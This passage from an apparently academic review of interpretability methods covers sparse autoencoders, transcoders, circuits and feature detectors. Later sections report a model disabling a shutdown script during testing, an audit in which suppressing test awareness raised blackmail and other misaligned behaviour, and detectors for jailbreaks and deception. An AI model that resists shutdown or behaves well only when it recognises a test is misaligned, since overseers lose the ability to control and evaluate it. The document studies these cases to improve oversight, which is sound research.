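| Gemma-2B | 5.94 | 6.41 | 8.34 | 16.91 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.30 | 6.21 | 8.24 | 16.46 | 16.97 |

The SAEs pass in all three models, but the standard is low. A program that ignored the context and always favoured common words would also beat a uniform guess.

The results for separate layers of Llama-3-8B are more informative. Using the SAE's reconstruction at layer 4 raised the loss from 5.3 to 15.7 bits and changed the model's top prediction more than 99% of the time. At layer 16, the loss was 10.7 bits. No amount of test data could produce a meaningful certificate at layers 4, 8, 12 or 16. The SAE at layer 30 got a certificate, even though the loss was 6.2 bits and the top prediction changed 33% of the time.

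Later layers did better partly because their reconstructions were more accurate, and partly because the remaining layers amplified the errors less. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 Small. Some of the damage in Llama may come from the test, because Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only a fixed number of the strongest latents in every SAE, including any SAEs that weren't trained to work that way.

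Two of their examples show how much the average leaves out. One prompt states that every violinist is a musician, that no musician is completely silent on stage and that Mira is a violinist. The model should then complete "Mira is not completely" with "silent". It did so with the reconstruction at layer 24, but predicted an exclamation mark with the reconstruction at layer 12. On a similar prompt about enzymes, it predicted the wrong next token at both layers, although layer 24 passes the certification test.

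Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that the certificate covers only predictions, not what any latent means or what causal role it has. In another test, they shuffled which latent received which strength, and the reconstruction became much worse. This shows that the learned directions matter for reconstruction, but they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might give the same result.

### Joining latents into circuits

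A single latent rarely explains a behaviour, so researchers look for the circuit of parts that produces it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, whose parts are SAE latents. To find these circuits, they insert SAEs into the model and estimate how much each latent matters to a task.

Ablating every latent separately would take too long, so researchers usually estimate the effects. They take an input, such as "47 + 63 =", and a version with different numbers. For each latent, they multiply the change in its strength between the two inputs by the slope, which is how much the output changes per unit of the latent's strength. For example, if a latent's strength falls from 5 to 1 and the slope is 0.2, the estimated effect is −4 × 0.2 = −0.8. The estimate can be poor if the slope varies between the two inputs, so researchers often improve it by averaging the slope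 at several points between them. The latents with the largest estimated effects form the circuit.

The SAE's error would disrupt the model, so researchers add it back:

$$x = \hat{x} + e$$

Here *e* is the reconstruction error on that input. With *e* included, the model produces exactly the same output as before. This would be true of any SAE, even one whose reconstruction was always zero, because *e* would then contain the whole activation. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the latents explain the output.

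When researchers ablate a latent, they usually hold the error *e* fixed, so any information about the same property in *e* stays in the model. In one study of sparse feature circuits, the SAEs left 6% of the variance unexplained at the first layer of a Gemma model and 53% at a later one. If latents seem unnecessary at a layer like the later one, the model may be using information in the error instead.

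Small circuits can also miss much of the behaviour. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpreted had a faithfulness of only 0.21. This score is based on outputs, and roughly, 0 means the circuit does no better than a model with every part replaced by its average, while 1 means it does as well as the full model. The circuits small enough for people to read therefore accounted for about a fifth of the model's performance on the task.

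### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE reconstructs an activation, but it doesn't show how the model turns one activation into the next. Much of that computation happens in MLP blocks, the layers of neurons that alternate with the attention layers. A transcoder approximates one of these blocks by learning to predict the block's output from its input, using a few active latents. In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent reads from one layer and can write to all later ones.

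Anthropic's attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues introduced in 2025, use cross-layer transcoders to trace a single prediction. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes a similar procedure with ordinary transcoders:

1. Replace every MLP block with its transcoder, and add the transcoder's error on this input.
2. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the factors that rescale activations.
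3. Calculate how much each active latent directly contributes to later latents and to the prediction.

With everything else frozen, these contributions add up, so researchers can draw them as a graph. The result matches the original model exactly, but only on that input, because the errors change from input to input. Researchers also freeze the attention patterns, so the graph can't show why the model attended to one word and not another.

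Without the error terms, the match can be much worse. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders then reproduced only about half of the model's top predictions. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), by contrast, transcoders for a model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the same top prediction as the model 98.7% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second study used its own prompts for one kind of task. But they show that researchers need to measure agreement on the prompts they are studying.

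Two other scores measure how much of a graph depends on errors. The replacement score is the share of influence from the input to the prediction that passes only through latents. The completeness score is more lenient because it measures each step separately, as the share of that step's input that doesn't come from errors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compared four kinds of transcoder on 100 prompts, and the best had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. We would expect small losses at every step to produce this gap. If each step keeps 90% of the influence, a path of four steps keeps 66% and a path of five keeps 59%.

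Even in the best of these graphs, almost 40% of the influence passes through something unexplained. The scores also depend on how many latents are active. One transcoder had the worst reconstruction of the four but the second-best replacement score. *Cross-Layer TopK* attributes that score to the transcoder having more active latents to carry the influence.

A perfect score still wouldn't show that the transcoder works like the block it replaces. Suppose a block adds two whole numbers from 1 to 3. A transcoder could have nine latents, one for each pair of numbers, each writing the correct sum for its pair. It would match the block on every pair with one active latent and no error, but it would be looking up answers while the block adds. The difference would appear only on a new input, such as 4 + 2. An attribution graph built on this transcoder would show a "2 and 3" latent causing the answer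 5, although the model contains no such part.

### Whether circuits are consistent and specific

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, mostly the same parts should matter on different examples of the task, and they should matter less to other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested both predictions on five models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six tasks, including two-digit addition, Boolean logic, school science questions and the Mary and John task.

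For each of 1,000 examples per task, they estimated every part's effect and kept the 10% of parts with the largest effects. A task's circuit consisted of the parts kept for at least half of its examples. They measured *consistency* as the average share of an example's kept parts that belonged to the task's circuit. For *specificity*, they compared the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit with the average accuracy loss when they ablated the other five tasks' circuits.

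They did this first with whole MLP blocks and attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), then with single neurons. On Gemma-2-2B, they also used latents from the SAEs whose unexplained variance is given above, holding the error term fixed.

| Parts of the circuit in Gemma-2-2B | Consistency | Extra accuracy lost from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| MLP blocks and attention heads | 91–100% | −0.2% |
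| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The last column is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy. Large components are consistent but not specific, while neurons and latents are fairly specific but inconsistent. The SAE was more consistent than neurons mostly because of addition, where it scored 41% and neurons scored 4%. Larger SAEs were no more consistent on the three tasks Li and Subramani checked.

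The result for large components is partly due to how few there are to choose from. Gemma-2-2B has 234 of them, so the top 10% contains about 24. On average, 20 to 24 of these were MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so circuits chosen this way have to overlap heavily whatever the tasks.

Low consistency is also less surprising for science questions, which cover many subjects, so we might expect different latents to matter for a question about planets and one about cells. It is more informative in the Mary and John task, where every example has the same form. When Li and Subramani ablated the 256 latents in that task's circuit, the model still got every answer right. When they ablated the top latents for each example separately, the correct name became far less likely. They conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, and that the latents that pick out the name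 vary from example to example. A circuit built from shared latents would therefore have missed the ones that produced the answer.

The choice of method matters at least as much as the choice of unit. Li and Subramani estimated the effects in two ways. For large components, the circuits the two methods found for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical. Under one of the methods, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Anyone who reports a circuit should check whether another method finds it.

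### Neurons

Neurons have an advantage over dictionary latents because they are part of the model. Researchers don't have to train anything to find them, and together they leave no reconstruction error. In Li and Subramani's tests, neurons were also about as specific as latents. Aryaman Arora and colleagues argued in 2026 that circuits made of neurons can be just as sparse as circuits made of latents.

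Li and Subramani's results don't clearly contradict this, although their average circuit contained 2,242 neurons and only 226 latents. For each example, they kept the top 10% of *all* neurons but only the top 10% of the latents whose strength had changed, so their method allowed roughly ten times as many neurons from the start. The latents did about as much as ten times as many neurons, but the comparison doesn't establish how many neurons the model needed.

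Many neurons are polysemantic, so a neuron can be part of the computation and still have no useful label. A neuron can also be part of the model without being the right unit, if later layers read only combinations of many neurons.

### Circles and curves

Some properties don't fit on a single direction. The days of the week repeat, for example, so a model can represent them as seven points on a circle, about 51 degrees apart. To find the day three days after Saturday, it can move three steps round the circle to Tuesday, whereas on a straight line it would go past the last day. The Monday direction alone can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, because the reading along it is 0.62 for both.

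An SAE could learn seven latents here, one for each day. Every label would be accurate, but none would include the order of the days, which the calculation depends on. The whole plane is a better candidate for the unit, and a plane may also be a better candidate than some of the latents that don't reappear after retraining. To test the plane, researchers should swap both coordinates together, so that the point stays on the circle.

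Engels and colleagues note that researchers have found circular representations in Mistral and Llama models. Researchers have also found features in small recurrent networks that don't fit into any flat subspace. These findings are good evidence that some features need more than one dimension, but they give little idea of how common such features are. Researchers have mostly found them by looking for properties they already expected to be circular.

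Nelson and colleagues start from a more general picture, in which activations lie on curved surfaces and an SAE covers each surface with flat patches. Suppose a model represents colour as a position on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE can use only one latent at a time to reconstruct the colour. The largest error is 0.43 with 7 evenly spaced directions, 0.22 with 14, and 0.11 with 28. Adding latents reduces the error, but no number of them is right, because the model doesn't divide colours into 7 or 28 kinds.

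This would explain why larger dictionaries keep splitting some latents into narrower ones, and how an SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the model's units. But the atomic theory and absorption could also explain splitting, and a curve in the activations might reflect only the data. Researchers would still have to show that later layers use the position along the curve.

### Pieces of the weights

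Activations are what a model computes, but its weights determine *how* it computes them. Parameter decomposition therefore looks for units in the weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, split each weight matrix *W* into a sum of simple pieces:

$$W x \approx u_1 (v_1 \cdot x) + u_2 (v_2 \cdot x) + \dots$$

Each piece measures how far the activation *x* extends along one direction, *v*, and writes that amount of another direction, *u*. This uses information from the weights, which an SAE is not given. In the earlier example, where the next layer read two numbers separately, SAE training favored the diagonal, but the weights would show which directions the layer reads.

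Many different sums give the same matrix, however. A matrix that copies two numbers unchanged is the sum of one piece for the horizontal and one for the vertical, but it is equally the sum of two pieces for the diagonals. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore set four requirements:

- The pieces must add up to the model's actual weights.
- As few pieces as possible should matter on any one input.
- The output should survive the ablation of any combination of the other pieces.
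- Each piece should be as simple as possible.

The requirement about combinations rules out a common kind of false explanation. Suppose two pieces have large effects that cancel out. Ablating both changes nothing, so they look unimportant, but ablating only one changes the output. With 1,000 supposedly unused pieces there are 2<sup>1000</sup> combinations, and random sampling could easily miss the harmful ones. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes an earlier method that sampled combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues instead search for the combination that does the most damage, and train the pieces to withstand it.

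They applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They report that the pieces balanced sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders did, split less, and were about as easy to interpret. The method also works on attention layers, where it found pieces spread over several attention heads. As a final test, they edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. A successful edit is stronger evidence than a label because it requires correctly predicting what the model will do with different weights.

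The main limitation is that this model is tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) demonstrates a related method on Qwen-3-8B, which is more than 100 times larger. This method narrows down the possible sums by tying each piece to the activation features it reads or writes. This helps only if those features are the right ones, so the method may inherit some of dictionaries' problems. For both methods, the evidence comes from the people who developed them, and nobody has yet tested the pieces with the full range of controls used on SAEs.

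### Models with sparse weights

Researchers can also change the model to make it easier to analyze. Barez and colleagues list weight-sparse training among the methods for building interpretable models. This training forces most of a model's weights to zero so that each neuron is connected to only a few others. Researchers then have far fewer connections to trace and can study the model's own parts without a dictionary or an error term.

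Even a complete account of how a sparse model closes brackets wouldn't show that an ordinary model does it the same way, because removing most of the connections may favour a different algorithm. To understand its main model this way, a company would have to train that model with sparse weights from the start, or show separately that it works like the sparse one. Sparse weights also don't guarantee that each neuron has one meaning.

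### Whether there has to be one correct set

The search for better units assumes that networks have real units to find. Bushnaq and colleagues treat pieces that meet all their requirements as strong candidates for a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they add that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

The uniqueness theorem of Peng and colleagues is compatible with the proof by Nelson and colleagues that one dictionary can allow several descriptions, because the two results rest on different assumptions about the dictionary and the data. Whether a real model meets either set of assumptions is an empirical question.

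The answer may also vary within a single model. If a later step only copies two numbers, the horizontal and vertical directions describe the step no better than the two diagonals do, and there is no fact about which pair it uses. But if the step sets any negative number to zero, the horizontal and vertical directions describe it better, because it acts on each of them separately and mixes the diagonals. Nonlinear steps like this can make one set of units better than another, and without them several sets may be correct.

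As on the pattern view, several descriptions can also be correct at different levels, just as a computer can be described in terms of transistors, logic gates or lines of code. But the lookup table for sums and the "giraffe" latent are not acceptable descriptions, because they fail on inputs where the model succeeds. A latent can therefore be a real unit of computation without belonging to the only correct dictionary, but it has to predict what the model will do when the inputs or the model's internal values change.

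## What an unvalidated feature may be used for

A dictionary can hold tens of thousands of latents, so researchers won't run every test described so far on each one, and they will use many that they have tested only partly or not at all. This is fine for some purposes. If a latent prompts someone to check something in the data, a mistake does little harm because the check will probably catch it. But if someone cites the latent as the reason a model lied, there may be no later check to catch a mistake.

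| Use | What the user has to show | Must the latent be a unit of computation? |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting a hypothesis | The hypothesis holds on new data | No |
| Detecting a concept | The detector is accurate on realistic inputs, and simpler detectors aren't better | No |
| Steering | The intended effect and the side effects, at the strength used | No |
| Explaining why the model acted | The label is right, the latent is repeatable, the model uses it in ordinary operation, and the missing part doesn't matter | Yes |
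| Claiming that the model lacks a harmful tendency | All of the above, and the tendency can't operate without activating the latent | Yes |

### Discovering concepts and acting on them

*Position*, whose authors include the three developers of the atomic theory, divides the uses of SAEs by whether the concept is chosen in advance. In detection and steering, someone picks a concept such as "dogs" and looks for a latent that matches it. In discovery, someone starts with a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and looks for a concept that answers it. The concept needn't be new, since a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks.

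The argument is that SAEs have mostly disappointed at acting on known concepts and done well at discovering unknown ones. It doesn't rule out the first use, and it notes some recent successes there. The main example of discovery is a 2025 study of headlines by Rajiv Movva and colleagues, which worked roughly like this:

1. Turn each headline into an embedding and train an SAE on the embeddings.
2. Pick the latents whose activity best predicts how much engagement a headline gets.
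3. Have a language model label those latents, and turn each label into a hypothesis, such as "headlines about protests get more engagement".
4. Mark which headlines fit the description, and use the marks to test the hypothesis.

The last step does not need the latent, so the test would still be fair even if the latent had missed half of the headlines about protests. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic modelling or counting phrases did, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

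The final test can reject a bad hypothesis, but it can't supply one that the SAE missed. It also needs fresh data, because if researchers screen 16,384 latents and keep those that pass the usual 5% significance threshold, about 820 will pass even if none is related to engagement.

*Position* also counts explaining a model's own behaviour as discovery. Jack Lindsey and colleagues studied a model that wrote a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was already active when the model had finished the first line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. Marking texts could not test this hypothesis, because it is about the model. *Position* points out that one can easily check whether a supposed addition latent is active during addition, but this establishes only that the information is present. A claim about planning requires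 intervening on the model, which Lindsey and colleagues went on to do. An untested latent can suggest hypotheses about texts or about the model, but the two kinds need different evidence.

### Detecting a known concept

A latent used as a detector has to accurately classify the inputs it will receive, whether or not the model uses it. In the invented example, someone looking for deception by hand could read only the 278 of 10,000 texts that activate the "deception" latent and find 80 of the 100 deceptive ones. Automatically blocking all 278 would also block 198 texts that aren't deceptive.

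A latent used as a detector should also be compared with simpler detectors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline appeared on the front page. As baselines, they trained five standard kinds of classifier, including logistic regression, on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For the SAE detectors, they trained a logistic regression on only the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between "yes" and "no" examples.

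With this many methods, some will win on some tasks by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore picked the method with the best validation score for each task and tested it on separate data, both with and without SAE detectors among the options. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an SAE detector for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE detectors slightly lowered the average test score. SAE detectors also brought no average improvement when examples were scarce or when one answer was much more common than the other. When they flipped some of the training labels, an SAE detector did no better than plain logistic regression.

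They also tested inputs that differed from the training data. One latent picked out English sentences containing "living room" with a score of 0.99, where the score is the chance that a detector ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. On French translations the score fell to 0.64, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The latent did not activate at all on the French phrase, a failure that tests in English alone would have missed.

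The study also shows how easily a weak baseline can make SAEs look useful. Earlier work at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE detectors that read every token of a text rather than only the last. When Kantamneni and colleagues tested such detectors on 60 of their datasets, the detectors beat baselines that read only the last token 19.6% of the time. SAE detectors that also read only the last token beat those baselines 2.2% of the time. When the baselines could read every token too, the every-token SAE detectors won 8.7% of the time.

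They then compared eight SAE designs published in 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant improvement in detection. The newer designs do reconstruct activations better, so *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the same project, cautions that better reconstruction may not mean a more useful SAE.

### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to AI safety, detecting when a user was asking a chat version of Gemma 2 9B for something harmful. They trained detectors on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is a trick for getting a model to comply, such as asking it to play a villain. The test set included jailbreaks that were not in the training set, and harmless requests that quoted harmful text,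 such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

A linear classifier trained on the full activations was almost perfect on both familiar and new prompts. The best single SAE latent couldn't even fit the training data well, and a detector using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on new ones. Further training of the SAE on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected a detector built from a few latents to cope better with new prompts, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns in the training data.

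They also trained a linear classifier on the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, and it too did worse on new prompts. This means the SAE had lost information about harmful intent, so picking different latents could not have fully fixed the problem.

The SAE did help Smith and colleagues notice that their harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. They removed these differences before comparing the detectors, and admit that this may have favoured the linear classifier, which could otherwise have learned the formatting. Similarly, a latent for punctuation helped Kantamneni and colleagues notice that text by ChatGPT ended in a full stop more often than text by people did. They later found the same flaw with logistic regression, so researchers should also compare SAEs with simple baselines when using them for discovery.

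### What failure at a task implies

These results are a good reason to use a linear classifier to detect harmful intent, but they are weaker evidence about whether the latents are real. Smith and colleagues suggest that the model may have no single feature for harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working correctly while the classifier combines many features. Or the model may have such a feature and the SAE may have failed to learn it, and only then would the SAE be a bad description of the model.

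Sam Marks, who helped develop sparse feature circuits, replied that even a perfect SAE might not have done better. He thought the experiment tested whether detectors generalise better when they rely on only a few concepts, which isn't really a claim about SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly concede about their own study that even a model's "true" features might give a detector only a mild advantage. Neel Nanda, a co-author of both studies, answered that he would have accepted a small gap, but that one this large means the SAE didn't find the right concept, whether or not the model has it.

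A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the right concept for a benchmark may not be the right one for the model. Suppose the model treats jokes about crime as harmful and the benchmark doesn't. A latent that tracked the model's concept exactly would be marked wrong on every such joke, but it would predict the model's refusals better than the benchmark's concept would. The commenter therefore suggested testing whether latents predict the model's later behaviour. This would be a better test of whether a latent is real, although the "giraffe" latent would pass it too.

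Success at detection doesn't prove that a feature is a real unit of the model's computation either, since SAEs with random directions had high single-latent scores. Another commenter reported that in experiments from 2023, directions found by linear classifiers were good for detection but useless for steering or ablation.

### Acting without labelled examples

Training a linear classifier requires labelled examples, which sometimes don't exist. Marks thinks interpretability has most to offer in these cases, and he attributes only about 35% of its expected value to discovering unanticipated problems. His view counts against any simple rule that SAEs are for discovery and other methods are for action.

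His example is a classifier that guesses people's professions from short biographies and has learned to rely on gender, like the one in the spurious correlation benchmark. If gender and profession always go together in the training data, more training on that data won't teach the classifier to separate them. Ablating the latents whose labels mentioned gender worked, but researchers later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, but he still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, since researchers could usually create the missing data with enough effort.

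For this use, the latents don't have to be units of computation, but editing them must have a real effect. The researcher should check that the edited classifier is more accurate on, say, male nurses and female surgeons, and no worse at telling professions apart in general. The check takes some labelled examples, but probably far fewer than retraining would.

A plausible label doesn't show that a latent will steer a model well. On AxBench, many latents with plausible labels steered poorly. A developer who wants to use a latent to make a chatbot flatter users less therefore needs to measure how much flattery remains and whether the answers have become rude or less accurate.

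### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 Google DeepMind post by Nanda and colleagues, proposes judging all interpretability research by what it lets people do. It recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for safety, such as catching deception in future models, and choose a *proxy task*, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They should then try the simplest methods first and develop complicated ones only if those fail.

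One of its case studies explains a model's behaviour without using any features. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in an environment that would shut it down partway through, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like resistance to being switched off. The researchers read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. This is good evidence against a strong drive to avoid shutdown, because a model with such a drive should still have resisted after the instruction was made clearer. The researchers didn't need to know which internal steps produced the behaviour to reach this conclusion, and the experiment reveals little about those steps.

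The post applies the same standard to latents. By that standard, a predicted change in behaviour, such as more blackmail after steering, is better evidence than a causal effect plus a plausible set of top passages. This is useful because behaviour is harder to misread than a label. But steering can change behaviour through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, so the standard favours useful interventions over correct descriptions of the model.

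The main objection is that a proxy can stop tracking the goal in cases that nobody tested. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a benchmark full of such admissions and still miss a model that lies strategically. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers should either commit to understanding the machine or admit that they are only improving a metric. He warns that tools meant to monitor a model's thoughts by describing its activations in words can produce descriptions of thoughts the model never had.

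Google DeepMind recommends looking for such failures deliberately and testing on different kinds of data. This helps, but nobody can test on models that don't exist yet. Knowing how a detector works can help too, because it suggests where to look for failures. If researchers had known that the lie detector responded only to explicit admissions, they could have predicted its failure without a strategic liar to test. Whether a latent is a real unit can therefore matter even to a pragmatist. The pragmatist can fairly reply that researchers rarely understand a latent well enough to make such predictions, and that a varied test set is available now.

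### Internal directions in a safety assessment

The post's leading example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. On Anthropic's existing alignment tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests, which might have been the only reason it behaved well. Lindsey's team used a pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction for test awareness, then subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The direction was not an SAE latent, and Google DeepMind says SAEs did no better.

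Google DeepMind says this revealed misalignment that the model actually had, but the two percentages don't support so strong a claim. Subtracting the direction may have made the model mistake the tests for real situations and act as it would outside them. It may also have caused misbehavior by disturbing the model in some other way, in which case part of the 8% is due to that disturbance. The post acknowledges in general terms that ruling out such side effects is a core difficulty.

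It also mentions that several other directions stopped the model from talking about being in a test but didn't lead it to blackmail anyone. Perhaps the model still recognised the tests and merely stopped mentioning them. Or perhaps the direction that raised the blackmail rate did something besides removing awareness. Subtracting random directions of the same size would help separate these explanations. So would trying situations where the model doesn't suspect a test, since removing its awareness of tests should change nothing there.

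How much this uncertainty matters depends on what Anthropic wanted to conclude. The result, together with the model's evident ability to recognise tests, is a good reason not to be reassured by the 0%, but a much weaker reason to think the model would misbehave 8% of the time if it believed the situations were real.

### Claiming that a tendency is absent

An audit that finds misbehaviour has examples to examine, but an audit that finds none is harder to interpret. Suppose auditors run a model through thousands of conversations and its "deception" latent never activates. The model may not have deceived anyone. But it may have deceived people in a way that this latent doesn't track, or the relevant information may have been in the reconstruction error.

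A "deception" latent with a good average score can still miss a whole category of lies, because misses are often systematic. If a narrower latent has absorbed insurance fraud, the "deception" latent could miss every lie of that kind, just as the "living room" latent missed the phrase in French every time. If a latent caught 80% of lies and its misses were random, the chance that it would miss five lies in a row would be only about 1 in 3,000.

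*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues that superposition and errors in current tools prevent very confident conclusions, even if models can't deliberately hide their thoughts. It still recommends interpretability as one safeguard among several. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding among the risks that interpretability creates.

A developer can reasonably report that certain latents stayed inactive if it also states which kinds of deception those latents have detected in tests and how often. It would need to show that the model can't deceive without activating one of them before claiming that the model has no tendency to deceive. This requires accounting for every internal route to deception, including any through the reconstruction error.

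## How untested interpretations accumulate

Gradually, and usually without intending to, researchers come to treat an untested latent as an established part of a model. One team publishes a latent with a suggestive label, another builds an experiment on that label, and a third cites the experiment while explaining something else. The label looks better supported each time, although nobody has tested it.

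### Searching many latents and showing the best one

Suppose researchers check all 16,384 latents in a dictionary for a connection with deception, using a test that an unrelated latent passes 0.1% of the time. Even if no latent is connected with deception, they should expect about 16 hits (16,384 × 0.001). If four latents are connected and the test catches them all, about 16 of the 20 hits will be flukes. Readers who see only the most striking hit can't know this.

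Many latents are active on similar text, so false hits can come in groups. The average is still 16, but several related latents that pass together can look like independent confirmation when they all passed because of the same coincidence.

Testing the hits again on fresh data removes almost all the flukes, since each has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing again. It doesn't remove systematic errors. If the deceptive texts in both datasets contain more quotation marks than the honest ones, a latent for quotation marks will pass both tests.

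Neuroscientists ran into the same problem earlier. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it tested many places without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights and finds patterns in its activations that correlate with whether a film review is positive. A correction for the number of tests would remove these correlations. The harder cases are effects that are too large to be chance but just as large in a random network.

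The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false hit among 16,384 latents below 5% would require a test that an unrelated latent passes only about once in 330,000 tries. Such a strict test would also reject many latents with a real but modest connection.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* uses a less drastic method that limits the share of false hits. It takes the 512 most active latents from an SAE on Pythia-70M and creates a decoy for each. The decoys have the same correlations with one another as the latents do, but no connection of their own to a film review's sentiment. The method keeps only latents that predict sentiment clearly better than their decoys. It kept 129 latents with a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, which would be about 13 of the 129.

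The paper concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but this doesn't follow. A latent for the past tense need not predict whether a review is positive, and a latent with a weak connection may have fallen below the selection threshold. The guarantee also assumes that the latents' strengths are normally distributed, which is doubtful when many of them are often exactly zero.

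### Reusing a label without its evidence

Public catalogues such as Neuronpedia let anyone look up a latent's label, often with a score that may be less informative than it seems. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored scores for 500 latents from an SAE on GPT-2 small. Language models had produced these scores by reading each label alongside passages with some tokens marked, and judging whether the marked tokens fitted the label. The catalogue had cropped the activating passages around the strongest activation, so the most active token was nearly always in the middle.

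Chen tested a rule that ignores the label and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked. It got 97.9% right, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the catalogue's code, but a rule that only counts the marks, and so depends less on the reconstruction, got 96.9%.

This doesn't show that the language models used the shortcut, and they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. But a score alone doesn't show how much the label contributed to it. One way to find out is to shuffle the labels between latents. On passages cropped at random places, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.331 when it had the right labels and at 0.013 when it had shuffled ones.

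Even when a label has been tested well, the evidence may support a different claim from the one researchers rely on. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, point out that researchers usually find latents through correlations and then use them for steering or ablation. Correlations can't establish what an intervention will do. If two numbers in an activation always rise and fall together, running the model on more ordinary text won't show what happens when only one changes.

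In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that a correlation-based method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the results, but their broader tests showed the same pattern. Among ablations that had some effect, predictions based on correlations were right about the direction of the effect in only 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 91% to 97% for predictions based on the model's own gradients.

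Researchers also reuse labels across different kinds of text. Lee and colleagues describe a case from 2024 in which a feature for refusing requests, found in chat data, failed to carry over when the same model read web text. Reused labels can also make SAEs look worse than they are, as Jørgensen and Hansen found with the catalogue labels on AxBench.

### Joining labels into an explanation

Suppose an explanation of a model's answer needs five labels, each of which is right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is

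$$0.8^5 \approx 0.33$$

About two in three such explanations therefore contain at least one wrong label, even though any single label is probably right. For the whole explanation to be right 80% of the time, each label would have to be right about 96% of the time.

The errors probably aren't independent, because the same language model often writes all the labels. Suppose it is better at some subjects than others, so that each label is right 95% of the time in half of the explanations and 65% of the time in the other half. The average is still 80%, but the chance that all five are right rises to

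$$\frac{0.95^5 + 0.65^5}{2} \approx 0.44$$

If the five labels were always right or wrong together, the chance that all five are right would be 80%. If the errors tended to fall in different explanations, it would be below 33%. It could be zero, because five labels that are each wrong 20% of the time could be wrong in such a way that every explanation contains exactly one error.

Shared errors make both perfect and very bad explanations more likely. In the example with two kinds of subject, the chance that at least three of the five labels are wrong is about 12%, compared with 6% when errors are independent. Shared errors are also harder to notice. If a language model mislabels five fiction latents as deception latents, the labels will be consistent with each other, which may persuade people that the explanation is right.

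### Rewording labels and shelving failures

In the invented "deception" example, the researchers had agreed to drop the label if ablating the latent harmed the model's performance on stories as much as on lies. A team with no such agreement could relabel the latent "deception in narratives". If that label then failed on honest novels, the team might change it to "dramatic deception". Each new label would fit all the results so far because the team wrote it to fit them.

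Changing a label after it fails a test is reasonable if the new label then faces a fresh test, but a pass becomes less convincing as the team tries more labels. If a wrong label has a 10% chance of passing, a team that can try five wrong labels, each on fresh data, has a 41% chance of seeing at least one pass. Readers can allow for this only if the team reports the failures. Numerical thresholds fixed in advance, like those McCann used, make this kind of rewording harder.

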